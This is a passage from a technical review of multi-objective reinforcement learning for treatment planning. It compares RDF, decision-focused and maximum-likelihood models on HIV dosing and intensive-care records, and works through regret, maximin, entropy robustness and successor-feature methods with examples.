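The objectives are a low viral load, a strong immune response, and sparing use of each of the two drugs. Viral load and immune response are scored on a logarithmic scale. The penalty for five days on a drug is about 0.31 for the reverse transcriptase inhibitor and 1.05 for the protease inhibitor. With equal weights, the first penalty has the same effect on the reward as a doubling of the viral load, and the second the same effect as an elevenfold rise. The printed formula has the wrong sign and would reward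 drug use, but the text calls the drug terms penalties.

The learned model is a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units and a limit on the total size of its connection weights. Training weights the four objectives equally, at 0.25 each, while the deployment weightings give each objective between 0.1 and 0.7. This is a comparatively mild test for decision-focused training, because with equal weights it has to take all four objectives into account.

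Sharma and colleagues report higher returns for RDF than for the other two models across the deployment weightings, and they show patient trajectories for three of those weightings. When the protease inhibitor carried a higher penalty, the RDF agent gave fewer doses of it than the decision-focused agent and still lowered the viral load about as much. When the immune response counted more, the RDF agent kept the cytotoxic T-cell count higher. Under the third weighting, both agents kept the viral load low. The RDF policy generally reduced the viral load within the first 200 days, or 40 treatment decisions.

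Sharma and colleagues appear to have tested the models on the same 13 weightings used in RDF training, because they planned at deployment with the same 13-output network architecture. If so, the test shows that one small model can serve 13 known weightings, but not that it can serve a new patient, who may need a weighting between them. The decision-focused dosing model lost most of its remaining tumour reduction within a change of 0.025 in the weight, far less than the gaps between the 13 weightings. A simple remedy would be to draw the test weights at random from the same range.

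### Intensive-care records

The third version applies the method to real patient records from MIMIC-IV, an anonymised database from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Sharma and colleagues selected patients aged 18 to 80 who stayed in intensive care for at least 24 hours and had at least seven readings of mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg in the first 72 hours. That left 5,939 stays: 2,000 for training, 1,500 for validation and 2,439 for testing.

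Four measurements describe a patient's state. Blood pressure, oxygenation and the Glasgow Coma Scale (a score for consciousness) each have two levels, and creatinine, a marker of kidney function, has three, which makes 24 states. The possible actions are to give a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), a bolus of fluid, both or neither. The model is a table of the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

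One objective rewards good blood pressure and creatinine, and the other rewards good oxygenation and consciousness. Training puts a weight of 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second. This test has the same weakness as 2D-World, because decision-focused training does not penalize errors about oxygen or consciousness. We should therefore expect a sharp loss for the decision-focused model, and the test doesn't show how it would do if the second objective had a small weight in training.

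With no simulator of these patients, Sharma and colleagues estimate returns by *importance sampling*, which reweights the recorded stays to resemble stays under the new policy. Each stay n has a weight at time t:

ρ_nt = product over k = 1 … t of π(a_nk | s_nk) / μ(a_nk | s_nk)

Here μ is the probability that the clinicians chose the recorded treatment, and π is the probability that the new policy would choose it. If clinicians gave a vasopressor in some state to one patient in five, and the new policy always gives it, a patient who received it counts five times and the others not at all. The estimate of the return is

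Ĵ(π) = Σ_t γ^t ( Σ_n ρ_nt r_nt ) / ( Σ_n ρ_nt )

where r_nt is the reward recorded for stay n at time t. The estimate does not depend on the learned table being correct, which is useful when the table is known to be too simple.

Its weakness is that the number of relevant stays shrinks quickly. If a policy that always picks one treatment agrees with the clinicians 70% of the time, about 3% of stays still count after ten steps, or roughly 70 of the 2,439 in the test set. To keep the policies within the range of the data, Sharma and colleagues forbid treatments with a probability below 3% in the training records.

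The method also assumes that the 24 states capture whatever influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Clinicians see much more than four coarse measurements. If they give vasopressors mainly to patients who look worse than their recorded state, the drug will seem less effective than it is. Splitting the records into training and test sets does not remove this bias, since both sets contain it. The bias also affects the three models unequally, because the decision-focused and RDF models are fitted to the same kind of estimate later used to rank them, while the maximum-likelihood model is fitted only to the transitions.

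By this measure the RDF model did best both at the training weights and away from them. The decision-focused model's return fell a lot when oxygenation and consciousness received more weight. The maximum-likelihood model's return varied less with the weights but was low throughout. Returns for this data set are relative to the estimated return of the clinicians' own treatment. Differences on that scale look small because even a patient in the worst state earns 30 of 60 points per step on the first objective and 40 of 60 on the second.

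Sharma and colleagues also looked at two groups separately, with a weight of 0.25 on the first objective for comatose patients and 1 for those with very low blood pressure. RDF did best in both. In one comatose patient's record, its policy recommended a vasopressor alone, which the clinician also gave, and the coma score rose in that period. This illustrates the policy, but a single record is not enough to validate it. The model groups all coma scores below 12 into one level, so it does not distinguish deep coma from drowsiness.

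These figures are estimates of how an artificial score would have changed, not patient outcomes, and the score includes neither survival nor recovery. The test on the records shows that RDF can run without a simulator, but the evidence that it leads to better decisions is stronger in the dosing test, where the true return can be measured.

### Whether the models are interpretable

The case for using RDF rather than a stored set of policies depends on people being able to interpret the model. Sharma and colleagues write in their conference paper's abstract that a transition model can help people "understand the dynamics involved in the decision-making process". But return-based training improves the decisions by making the model describe those dynamics less accurately.

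The drug level halves in about 2.5 steps in the accurate dosing equation, 3.7 in the RDF model and 1.6 in the decision-focused model. The RDF equation is therefore wrong as a description of the drug, but a clinician who corrected it would remove some of the caution that makes the schedule suitable for patients with a low tolerance for side effects.

The intensive-care model has the same problem. Sharma and colleagues report that the table does not account for a patient's earlier condition, and that the RDF model compensates by learning some transitions opposite to those the average patient's record suggests. They present this as a strength because the resulting policy scores better.

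They also argue that a readable model lets clinicians spot associations that make no sense, for instance because an important variable is missing from the data. This works well for a maximum-likelihood model, where a strange coefficient indicates a fault in the data or the model class. In an RDF model, the same coefficient may be a distortion that improves the return. Clinicians can't tell the two apart by reading the equation, and can only find out by changing the coefficient, planning again and measuring the return.

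Accurate equations do not guarantee good treatment either. A clinician who checked the maximum-likelihood equation for the drug would approve it, but that model produced by far the worst dosing policies in the April 2023 results. The HIV network is hard to judge by inspection because it has about 550 parameters even with a single hidden layer.

A linear or tabular RDF model is transparent, in that anyone can trace how its numbers lead to a treatment plan, but it is not a reliable account of the disease. A hospital could use the maximum-likelihood model to describe the patient and the RDF model to plan the treatment, and show clinicians where the two disagree. Clinicians would then have to review the planned schedules for a range of reward weights, because the coefficients alone do not show which errors change a dose.

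## Choosing for the worst weighting instead of the average

A hospital that reviews treatment schedules across a range of weights also needs a rule for judging a policy over the whole range. The RDF method uses the average return, but an average can hide bad results at some weights, as it did for the decision-focused dosing model. The hospital could instead judge a policy by its lowest return or its highest regret across the range.

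### Three criteria

Suppose three policies have the following returns on two objectives: A = (20, 0), B = (7, 7) and C = (14, 5). The weight w on the first objective can be anything from 0 to 1, and all values are equally likely. The hospital could choose the policy with the highest average return over the range. It could also choose the one whose lowest return is highest, which is the *maximin* criterion. Or it could calculate each policy's maximum regret,

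max over w of [ J*_w − J_w(π) ]

where J*_w is the best return available under w, and choose the policy for which this is lowest. That is the *minimax regret* criterion.

| Policy | Return at w = 1 | Return at w = 0 | Average return | Lowest return | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | **10** | 0 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | **7** | 13 |
| C | 14 | 5 | 9.5 | 5 | **6** |

Each criterion picks a different policy. B never earns less than 7, but it earns 13 points less than the best policy if only the first objective matters. C is always close to the best policy, though it isn't the best at either end of the range.

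Maximising the average return over the range does not protect a single fixed policy against the worst weighting. The policy's return is linear in w, so its average return equals its return at the average weight, here w = 0.5, and maximising the average is the same as ordinary training at w = 0.5. This equivalence does not hold for an agent that replans for each w, so averaging helps RDF more than it helps a fixed policy.

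The maximum regret in the table always occurs at w = 0 or w = 1. A fixed policy's regret is the convex curve J*_w minus the policy's straight line, so it is also convex and is highest at an endpoint. With more objectives, the maximum lies at a corner of the set of allowed weightings.

The criteria lead to different choices only if the range of weights is wide enough. Policy A is best at every weight between 0.5 and 1, so it ranks first under all three criteria for that range.

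### Units and zero points

Changing the units of an objective can change all three choices. If the second objective is recorded in units a tenth as large, the policies earn (20, 0), (7, 70) and (14, 50). The average and minimax regret now select B, and maximin selects C.

Adding a constant to an objective can change only the maximin choice. Suppose every policy gets 10 extra points on the second objective, making the returns (20, 10) for A, (7, 17) for B and (14, 15) for C. The average still picks A and regret still picks C, because under any given weighting the extra points are the same for every policy. But the lowest returns are now 10, 7 and 14, so maximin switches from B to C. In the intensive-care test, even a patient in the worst state earned points on both objectives, so a maximin choice would have depended partly on those arbitrary baseline points.

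With the 0-to-1 rescaling that Sharma and colleagues use in their evaluation, C's maximum regret is 0.46, and A's and B's are both 1. The rescaling removes the influence of the units at the two ends of the range, but it also hides how large the differences are.

### Raising the worst objective

If the range includes every possible weighting, a policy's lowest return is its return on its worst objective. Maximin then means choosing the policy with the highest return on its worst objective, which is the aim of max-min multi-objective learning.

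If the agent can choose between policies at random, the highest return it can guarantee, whatever the weights, equals the lowest point of the curve J*_w. A learner can therefore search for the hardest weighting by training a policy on the current weights, moving some weight to the objective with the lower return, and repeating. In the example, the curve is lowest for w up to about 0.22, where B is the best policy and earns 7.

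Ties can make this search misleading. Suppose the only policies are A and E, where E earns (0, 10). The hardest weight is w = 1/3, where both earn 6.7. But each earns nothing on one objective, so neither is a good worst-case choice. The solution is to pick A at random one time in three and E otherwise, which earns an average of 6.7 on both objectives. A learner that finds the hardest weight and keeps either one of the tied policies would miss this mixture. In a hospital, the mixture's guarantee would hold only on average across many patients, since each patient gets just one treatment.

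### Random policies as protection against reward changes

Many reinforcement-learning methods reward the agent for acting at random:

maximise E[ Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) + α H(π(· | s_t)) ]

The *entropy* H is zero if the policy always takes the same action in a state, and highest if it takes all actions equally often. RDF's soft planner solves a problem of this kind, where the temperature α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is usually used to encourage exploration, but it also gives some protection against changes in the reward.

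Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, show that maximising reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximising the worst-case return over a set of modified rewards r̃. With α = 1, the set contains every r̃ for which

E_π[ Σ_t log Σ_a exp( r(s_t, a) − r̃(s_t, a) ) ] ≤ ε

The number ε limits the changes an imagined adversary can make to the reward. Lowering an action's reward uses up this allowance quickly because of the exponential, while raising the reward frees some up. The condition averages over the states the policy visits, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many.

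For a single choice between n actions, the result can be checked by hand. With a budget of log n, the adversary may choose any r̃ for which exp(r − r̃) averages at most 1 over the actions, which includes the original reward r. A policy's worst-case return is its expected reward plus its entropy minus log n. Since log n is the same for every policy, the policy that maximizes worst-case return also maximizes expected reward plus entropy.

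Eysenbach and Levine use an example with two actions worth 2 and 1. The entropy-regularised policy takes the better action 73% of the time and earns 1.73 under the original reward and at least 1.62 under any reward in the set. A policy that always takes the better action earns 2 under the original reward, but as little as 1.31 under another reward in the set.

In the worst case for the regularised policy, the adversary lowers the value of the better action by 0.38 and raises the other's by 0.62, so both are worth 1.62. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) shows more generally that, for the optimal regularised policy, the worst-case changes match each action's *advantage*, meaning how far the action's value is above or below the policy's own value.

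Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extend the argument to other kinds of regularisation. Their adversary can choose any reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the original one. They also prove that the regularised policy is optimal under the reward the adversary chooses, which they consider particularly striking. For entropy, however, that reward has the form

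r′(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) ]

for some function V. Adding the discounted value of the next state gives V(s) whatever the action, so every policy is optimal under this reward. The useful part of the theory is the limit on how far the return can fall.

### How much this helps when the weights change

The set of modified rewards covers some changes of weights much better than others. In another of Eysenbach and Levine's examples, an action is a number between −10 and 10, and the reward includes a penalty for the squared distance from a desired action. By their formula, halving the weight of this penalty requires a budget of about 4 per step. Doubling it requires roughly 100 if the desired action is 0 (a calculation that is not in the paper). It is easy to guarantee that the return will stay high when a penalty becomes less important, but a hospital is more likely to need protection when side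 effects start to matter more.

The four treatments from the beginning of the report show how randomness can reduce reward. With α = 0.1 and a weight of 0.75 on symptom relief, the regularised policy chooses A 73% of the time, B 21%, and C and D about 3% each. In training it earns 0.605, compared with 0.65 for always choosing A. When the weight falls to 0.4, it earns 0.465, compared with 0.44 for A and 0.56 for B, the best treatment. The policy gives up 0.045 in training to gain 0.025 later, and some of the loss comes from treatment D, which is not the best choice under any weighting. An agent that knows the new weights and has a correct model can switch to B. Entropy is more useful when the agent isn't told that the reward has changed.

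Eysenbach and Levine tested reward changes on four standard control tasks. Entropy-regularised and standard policies both did well under the original reward, but only the regularised ones did well under the worst-case reward. That reward is r − log π, whose expected value is the original reward plus the policy's entropy. The test therefore scores every policy on the quantity that only the regularised method was trained to maximise. The result confirms the theorem but gives little evidence of how the policies would do under ordinary changes of reward.

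Their tests with changed surroundings are more independent. In one, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the worst place to move the hole. The standard and entropy-regularised policies both succeeded almost every time after small moves. After moves of 1.5 or 2 cm, only the regularised policy succeeded, and after larger moves neither did. The regularised policy had learned many routes to the hole, whereas the standard one always used the same one. Eysenbach and Levine stress that protection requires a relatively large entropy bonus.

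Husain and colleagues changed the reward during training and tested the policies on the original reward. In a pendulum task, they added about 5 points to every reward of −5 or less, which made bad positions look better than they were. In a simulated running task, they added about 3 points to every reward of zero or less. In both tasks, some entropy improved the return on the original reward, but too much made it worse. Someone therefore has to choose α, and the best value depends on a reward change that may not have happened yet.

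### Minimax regret for an uncertain reward

Maximin bases the choice of policy on the weightings that give the lowest rewards, even when every policy earns little under them. Regret measures only the losses that a different policy would have avoided. Regan and Boutilier argue for regret on these grounds in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009; preprint 2012). Because it is hard to get people to state exact rewards, Regan and Boutilier look for a policy that is good enough for every reward still considered possible.

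Their method describes a policy by its *visitation frequencies*. For each state and action, f(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is then a plain sum:

J(f) = Σ_s,a r(s, a) f(s, a)

Not every table of numbers describes a possible policy. The visits to each state must equal the visits that start there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

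Σ_a f(s′, a) = start(s′) + γ Σ_s,a T(s′ | s, a) f(s, a)

Both equations are linear in f, so a linear program can find the best policy for a known reward. To minimise the maximum regret instead, the program looks for the smallest number δ such that

Σ_s,a r(s, a) g(s, a) − Σ_s,a r(s, a) f(s, a) ≤ δ

for every possible reward r and every rival policy g. There are infinitely many such conditions, but few of them matter. Regan and Boutilier add them one at a time. They find the best f for the conditions listed so far, then look for the reward and rival policy that give this f the most regret. If that regret is higher than δ, they add the pair to the list and solve again. Otherwise f is the solution.

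The three-policy example needs only two conditions. If the search starts with A, the adversary picks w = 0, where B earns 7 more. With only this condition, the program's solution is B, and the adversary picks w = 1, where A earns 13 more. With both conditions, the solution is to choose A with probability 4/11 and C with probability 7/11. Its maximum regret is 3.8, compared with 6 for C alone, and no weight between 0 and 1 gives higher regret. Visitation frequencies allow such mixtures automatically because a weighted average of two possible tables is also a possible table.

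### Why the problem is hard, and why reward weights make it easier

The difficult step is finding the adversary's best response, because the adversary must choose the reward and the rival policy together. Regan and Boutilier use a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each state and action. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) cites a proof by Xu and Mannor that computing minimax regret is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

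The 2010 paper speeds up the search by first listing the *nondominated* policies, those that are optimal for at least one possible reward. The adversary's rival policy must be on this list, so the search can test each listed policy with a small linear program instead of solving one large integer problem. On small random problems, this was about ten times as fast, not counting the time to make the list.

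Making the list becomes expensive as the number of free numbers in the reward grows. Regan and Boutilier measured this on problems with 64 states, averaging over 20 instances:

| Free numbers in the reward | Nondominated policies | Time to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered much less. With a simple reward that depended on two features of the state, going from 4 to 64 states raised the average number of policies only from 3.5 to 11.

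A partial list of policies is often enough. The list's error is the largest amount, under any possible reward, by which its best policy falls short of the best policy overall. If C is missing from the example's list, the error is 1.15, which occurs at w = 0.35. Regan and Boutilier prove that the computed minimax regret is too low by at most this error, and that the chosen policy's maximum regret exceeds the true minimum by at most twice this error. In problems with 256 states and six free numbers, 500 policies were enough to bring the relative error in minimax regret below 2%. Listing them took under two hours, and each regret calculation then took less than half a second.

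Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, found a faster way to list the nondominated policies. Each of these policies is optimal in its own region of possible rewards. Their algorithm works out the boundaries of one region, steps across each boundary and records the policy on the other side. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, while the earlier method's grows faster. An approximate version moves along random straight lines through the regions. On problems with 64 states and about 10,700 nondominated policies, it brought the error below 5% in 26 seconds, compared with 243 seconds for the earlier method. But it needed about 730 policies, while the earlier method needed only 72 because that method searches for the most useful policies first.

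Much of this difficulty disappears when only the reward weights are uncertain. If each of 50 rewards has an independent interval, the set of possible rewards has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a million billion, and the maximum regret may lie at any of them. With two objectives and a range for w, there are two corners. The HIV task has four, each with the highest allowed weight on one objective. If the transition function is known, it is enough to plan once for each corner and then solve one linear program.

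### Asking about the reward

Regan and Boutilier also use regret to decide which questions to ask. Each question has the form "is this reward at least b?", and the answer cuts the interval for that reward in half. They choose questions about rewards that are still uncertain and that either the current policy or the adversary's policy would collect often.

They tested this on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 rewards. On average, the program needed fewer than 100 questions, or fewer than two per reward, to find a policy it could prove optimal. Most of the rewards were still quite uncertain, and the total length of their intervals was 68% of the original. A simpler strategy that always asked about the widest interval reduced the total length to 16%, but it lowered regret more slowly. The program does not need to know the reward precisely if the remaining uncertainty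 cannot change the decision. In the three-policy example, if a clinician says that w is at least 0.5, that is enough to choose A.

The researchers compared regret with maximin, using a variation of a linear-programming method by McMahan, Gordon and Blum. The maximin policies took less time to compute but lost much more return under the true reward. After the earliest stages, the regret-based method even had better worst-case returns than maximin, because its questions were more informative.

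One test, in which a program divided computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. The regret-based method came close to zero regret after 200 questions, and its questions covered only 12% of the combinations, compared with 68% for the maximin method.

In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier applied the approach to a system that prompts people with dementia through everyday tasks such as washing their hands. A caregiver must say how much it matters to finish the task, avoid delays and avoid intrusive prompts. The program kept fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies so that it could respond within a second. When this set of policies was fixed, the guaranteed limit on regret stopped falling at about 18% of its initial value. When the program used the ten seconds between answers to remove policies that had become irrelevant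 and add new ones, it found the optimal policy after about 60 questions.

These results come from simulations in which the answers always agree with a fixed true reward. Real caregivers may be inconsistent or unsure, and the 2009 paper leaves noisy answers to future work.

### When the transition function is wrong

Regan and Boutilier assume the transition function is known. They use it in the equation that determines which visitation frequencies are possible. If a learned model replaces it, the frequencies and the regret limit both describe what would happen in the model, which may differ from what happens in the real environment.

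The limit can be far too low. Suppose a fourth policy, F, earns (4, 4), but a faulty model predicts (16, 6) for it while predicting the returns of A, B and C correctly. According to the model, F has a maximum regret of 4, the lowest of any single policy, so the agent chooses it. In reality, F earns 16 points less than A at w = 1.

Planning again for each weight avoids this loss at the ends of the range but creates another in the middle. At w = 0 the agent correctly chooses B, and at w = 1 it correctly chooses A, so its regret is zero at both ends. Between 0.1 and 0.6, the model predicts that F is best. Just below 0.6, the agent earns about 4 instead of 12, so its regret is almost 8. The maximum regret of an agent that plans again with a faulty model therefore need not be at an end of the range.

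### Fitting a model for the lowest regret

Replacing RDF's average with maximum regret gives a different objective for the model:

θ_MMR = argmin over θ of max over w of [ max over θ′ of J_w(θ′) − J_w(θ) ]

The inner maximum is the best true return that any model in the class can achieve under w. To calculate a candidate's worst-case regret over a test grid of 11 weightings, a learner would first have to fit 11 separate models, one to find the maximum for each weighting, like the per-weight oracle in the experiments. Choosing by the average requires none of these models, because the best achievable returns do not depend on θ and so do not affect which candidate has the lowest average regret.

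The return of the best policy found directly in the simulator takes less computation to use as a reference. It can distort the result, though, because a simple model class may do badly under some weightings whatever its parameters. Suppose no model in the class can come within 10 points of the best policy at w = 0.6. The maximum regret is then at least 10 for every candidate, so reducing a loss of 9 points at another weight doesn't improve a candidate's score, however easy that would be. Comparing each model with the best in its class at each weight avoids this.

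Imperfect training can also leave the reference return below the true maximum. In one of the April 2023 dosing tests, the RDF model beat the decision-focused model by one point under the training weights. If the decision-focused model served as the reference, RDF's regret would be −1, but regret measured against the true maximum can't be negative. A reference that is too low makes regret look smaller than it is at that weighting, so the search gives that weighting too little priority. The learner can reduce this error by using the best return any of its models has achieved under each weighting as the reference, and updating it during training.

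The maximum also makes gradients less steady than the average does, because only the worst weighting contributes to each update of θ, and lowering its regret may make another weighting the worst. A learner could instead average over the few weightings with the highest regret, or use the same kind of soft maximum that RDF uses in its planner.

The method now depends less on a separate floor for the training weights. If those weights lie in the range and the maximum regret is 3, the model scores under them at most 3 points below the best model in its class. A hospital that wants a stricter limit under the training weights can still add the floor.

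It is unclear how much this objective would improve on RDF. In the dosing test, training for the average was enough to prevent the sharp fall in tumour reduction. Reporting the largest gap between the RDF model and the per-weight oracle, along with the average gap, would show whether the RDF model still does badly enough at any weighting to justify the extra work of training for the worst one.

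## Learning the environment before the reward weights are known

Fitting a model for the average or the worst weighting requires specifying the range of weights before training. An agent can avoid this by learning a model of the environment without any weights and applying the weights only when it acts. With enough experience, the agent becomes nearly optimal for every weighting, provided its model class contains the true environment. More experience eventually stops helping if the class is too simple.

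### Exploring without weights

The developers of a self-driving car don't know their future passengers, some of whom will want a steady ride and others fast acceleration. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, use this example to introduce *preference-free exploration*. In the exploration phase, the agent acts in the real environment and records what happens, but has no reward weights. In the planning phase, it receives weights w and must produce a policy π_w without collecting more data. The method succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

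J*_w − J_w(π_w) ≤ ε for all w at once

Each episode lasts H steps without discounting, and each objective pays between 0 and 1 per step, so no return exceeds H. During exploration, the agent repeats three steps:

1. It estimates each transition probability by counting. If it has tried action a in state s 50 times and reached s′ in 10 of them, the estimate is 0.2.
2. It gives each state-action pair a bonus that shrinks as the number of tries N grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√N.
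3. It plans in the estimated model with all reward weights set to zero, so the bonus is the only reward, and follows the plan for one episode.

During exploration, the agent's plans lead it to the least explored parts of the environment, even if reaching them takes several steps. Once the weights are known, the agent plans for the weighted reward plus a smaller bonus, which keeps its value estimates from being too low. Because the exploration bonus is larger, the loss in planning is at most a constant multiple of the error during exploration, whatever the weights.

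Wu and colleagues prove that the number of episodes this takes is, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

K = min{d, S} · H³ · S · A / ε²

| Symbol | Meaning | Why it affects the number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| S, A | Number of states and of actions | Each of the S · A pairs needs its own estimate |
| ε | Largest acceptable loss of return | Halving a sampling error takes four times as much data |
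| H | Steps per episode | Returns grow with H, and an early error affects all later steps |
| d | Number of objectives | The estimates must work for all weightings at once, and more objectives allow more varied weightings |

The factor min{d, S} stops growing at S because a value function is a list of S numbers, so it can vary in at most S independent ways. With 20 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, two objectives and a tolerance of 1 point out of 10, the formula gives 80,000 episodes. With 20 or more objectives, it gives 800,000, the same as for an agent that must be ready for any reward function. Knowing the two objectives in advance therefore cuts exploration by a factor of ten in this example, even if their weights are unknown.

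Wu and colleagues construct environments in which every algorithm needs at least min{d, S} · H² · S · A / ε² episodes, up to a constant. This lower bound is smaller than the upper bound by only one factor of H, so no other method could do much better.

The result also covers rewards that aren't weighted sums, as long as the combined reward at each step is bounded and changes smoothly with w. It doesn't cover the mine owner's wish to please two clients, because that preference concerns the totals at the end, not the reward at each step.

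### The step that needs a correct model class

The guarantee depends on the counting in step 1. A table with a separate entry for every state, action and next state can represent any transition function, so its estimates approach the true transition probabilities as the counts grow. The proof requires the bonus to be at least as large as the remaining error, which is possible because both shrink at the same rate.

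In a misspecified model, part of the error remains however much data the model is trained on. For example, the maximum-likelihood model of 2D-World predicts horizontal moves that are 1.75 units too long, whether it is trained on a hundred recorded moves or a million. Over that range, the 1/√N part of the bonus becomes a hundred times smaller, so the agent has almost no bonus left to offset the error.

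Using a table doesn't guarantee a correct class either. In the mountain-car test, the car's next move depends on where it is within a cell of the table. The counts converge to an average over the positions in the cell that exploration reached, and a policy that enters the cell elsewhere will get different results.

Preference-free exploration keeps the agent's current goal from shaping its data, but covering the environment evenly can make a small model worse. In Joseph and colleagues' two-valley mountain car task, a model fit by maximum likelihood did better after the researchers deleted the data on the valley the car never needed, data that thorough exploration would have collected.

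### Storing what each policy will collect

An agent can also prepare for new weights without a transition model. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each policy by the *features* it will meet, which are the measurable quantities that rewards depend on. Here the features at each step are the K separate rewards, written as a list φ = (R₁, …, R_K). The *successor features* of an action are their expected discounted sum if the agent takes the action once and follows policy π afterwards:

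ψ_π(s, a) = E[ φ₀ + γ φ₁ + γ² φ₂ + … ]

The value of the action under any weights is then a dot product, which means multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up:

Q_π,w(s, a) = Σ_k w_k ψ_π,k(s, a)

This is the same decomposition as for the return of a fixed policy, but the agent keeps it for every state and action. Successor features also satisfy a Bellman equation,

ψ_π(s, a) = E[ φ + γ ψ_π(s′, π(s′)) ]

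so the agent can learn them from experience with the usual methods for action values. When the weights change, it recalculates the values of all its stored policies without further learning.

To act, it uses *generalised policy improvement*. In each state, it looks up the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value anywhere in the list:

π(s) = argmax over a of max over i of Q_πi,w(s, a)

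Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy when the stored values are exact. If those values are off by up to e, the resulting policy can be worse than the best stored policy by at most 2e / (1 − γ).

### An example with two stored policies

Suppose an agent makes two choices in a row, with rewards on two objectives and no discounting.

| First choice | Reward | Second choices available |
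|---|---|---|
| Left | (10, 0) | (4, 0) or (0, 10) |
| Right | (0, 4) | (4, 0) or (0, 10) |
| Middle | (0, 0) | (13, 0), (0, 13) or (12, 12) |

Policy 1 is best for weights (1, 0). It goes left, then takes (4, 0), for a total of (14, 0). Policy 2 is best for weights (0, 1). It goes right, then takes (0, 10), for a total of (0, 14). From the middle, policy 1 would take (13, 0) and policy 2 would take (0, 13).

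The new weights are (0.5, 0.5). The table shows the successor features of each first choice, with their value under these weights.

| First choice | Then follow policy 1 | Value | Then follow policy 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (14, 0) | 7 | (10, 10) | **10** |
| Right | (4, 4) | 4 | (0, 14) | 7 |
| Middle | (13, 0) | 6.5 | (0, 13) | 6.5 |

Following either stored policy from start to finish earns 7. Generalised policy improvement goes left because of the 10 in the table, then compares the second choices and takes (0, 10). It earns 10 with a combination of choices that neither stored policy makes.

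But the best plan is to go to the middle and take (12, 12), which earns 12. The agent misses it because neither stored policy would take (12, 12), so the middle looks worth only 6.5.

### How far the weights can move

A second theorem limits this kind of loss by the distance between the new weights and those of the stored policies. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, extend it to changing dynamics. If the dynamics stay the same, their version reduces to

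Q*_w − Q_π,w ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) · [ φ_max · min over i of ‖w − w_i‖ + ‖w‖ · ρ ]

Here π is the policy from generalised policy improvement, w_i are the weights for which stored policy i is optimal, φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector and ρ is the largest error in the stored successor features. Lengths and distances are Euclidean.

With two rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, φ_max is about 1.41 and no return exceeds 10. If the successor features are exact and the weight on the first objective moves from 0.75 to 0.70, the agent loses at most 2 points of return. If the weight moves to 0.5, the limit is 10 points, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 10 anyway.

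This bound is loose, but with exact successor features, the possible loss shrinks to zero as the new weights approach those of a stored policy. Planning in a misspecified model has no such guarantee. In the mountain-car test, replanning with a decision-focused model could fail after the weight changed by only 0.01.

Successor features avoid such errors if they are learned in the real environment or an accurate simulator, but not if they are calculated with a misspecified transition model. A neural network that stores them will also have some error ρ. Because successor features cover only the stored policies, the agent's performance depends on which policies it has.

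### Choosing which policies to store

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, address this by treating the features as objectives. A policy's successor features are then its returns on each objective, so the agent needs a *convex coverage set*, which contains an optimal policy for every weighting. Generalised policy improvement never does worse than the best stored policy, so it is optimal for all weights once the agent has such a set.

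*Optimistic linear support* builds the set by training for one weighting at a time. The best achievable return is a convex function of the weights, so between two weightings the learner has already solved, it can't rise above the straight line joining their returns. The learner next trains for the weighting where that line is furthest above the return of its best existing policy.

In the example, let w be the weight on the first objective. The learner first trains at w = 1 and w = 0, where the best return is 14, and stores policies 1 and 2. At w = 0.5, both policies earn 7, but the straight-line upper bound is 14. Training at w = 0.5 produces the policy that earns (12, 12), which closes most of the gap. The largest remaining gaps are at w = 6/7 and w = 1/7, where the best stored policies earn 12 and the upper bound is about 13.4. Training at these two weights finds nothing better, so the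 search ends after five training runs with three policies that include an optimal one for every weighting.

The argument holds only if each training run finds the best policy or one close to it. A search run entirely inside an inaccurate model of the environment can produce a set of policies that covers every weighting in the model but performs badly in the real environment.

### When the dynamics change too

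Successor features depend on the transition function as well as the policy. They can't help with patients who clear a drug more slowly than the patients in the training environment. Nikulski and colleagues address such cases by writing the transition function as a weighted sum too, with its own list of weights p. Their *robust successor features* τ form a table with a row for each entry of p and a column for each objective, and the value of an action is

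Q = Σ_j Σ_k p_j τ_jk w_k

The formula can take a new patient's p and w without retraining, but it applies the new dynamics only to the next step and uses the stored dynamics after that. The theoretical limit on the loss therefore grows quickly with the difference between the new and stored dynamics. With feature lists and weights of length 1 and γ = 0.9, a total difference of 0.01 between the old and new transition probabilities adds 20 points to the limit, which makes it too high to be useful if returns are between 0 and 10.

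The experiment uses a 3 × 4 grid with a goal worth 1 point and a trap worth −1. Each step carries a small penalty, and the agent sometimes slips sideways. Nikulski and colleagues trained their method on four combinations of step penalty (0.02 or 0.2) and probability of moving as intended (0.65 or 0.95). They then tested it on 620 combinations, giving it the true penalty and probability each time, and averaged the results over five runs.

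| Method | Training environments | Average error in action values | States with the optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | 4 | 0.063 | 93.6% |
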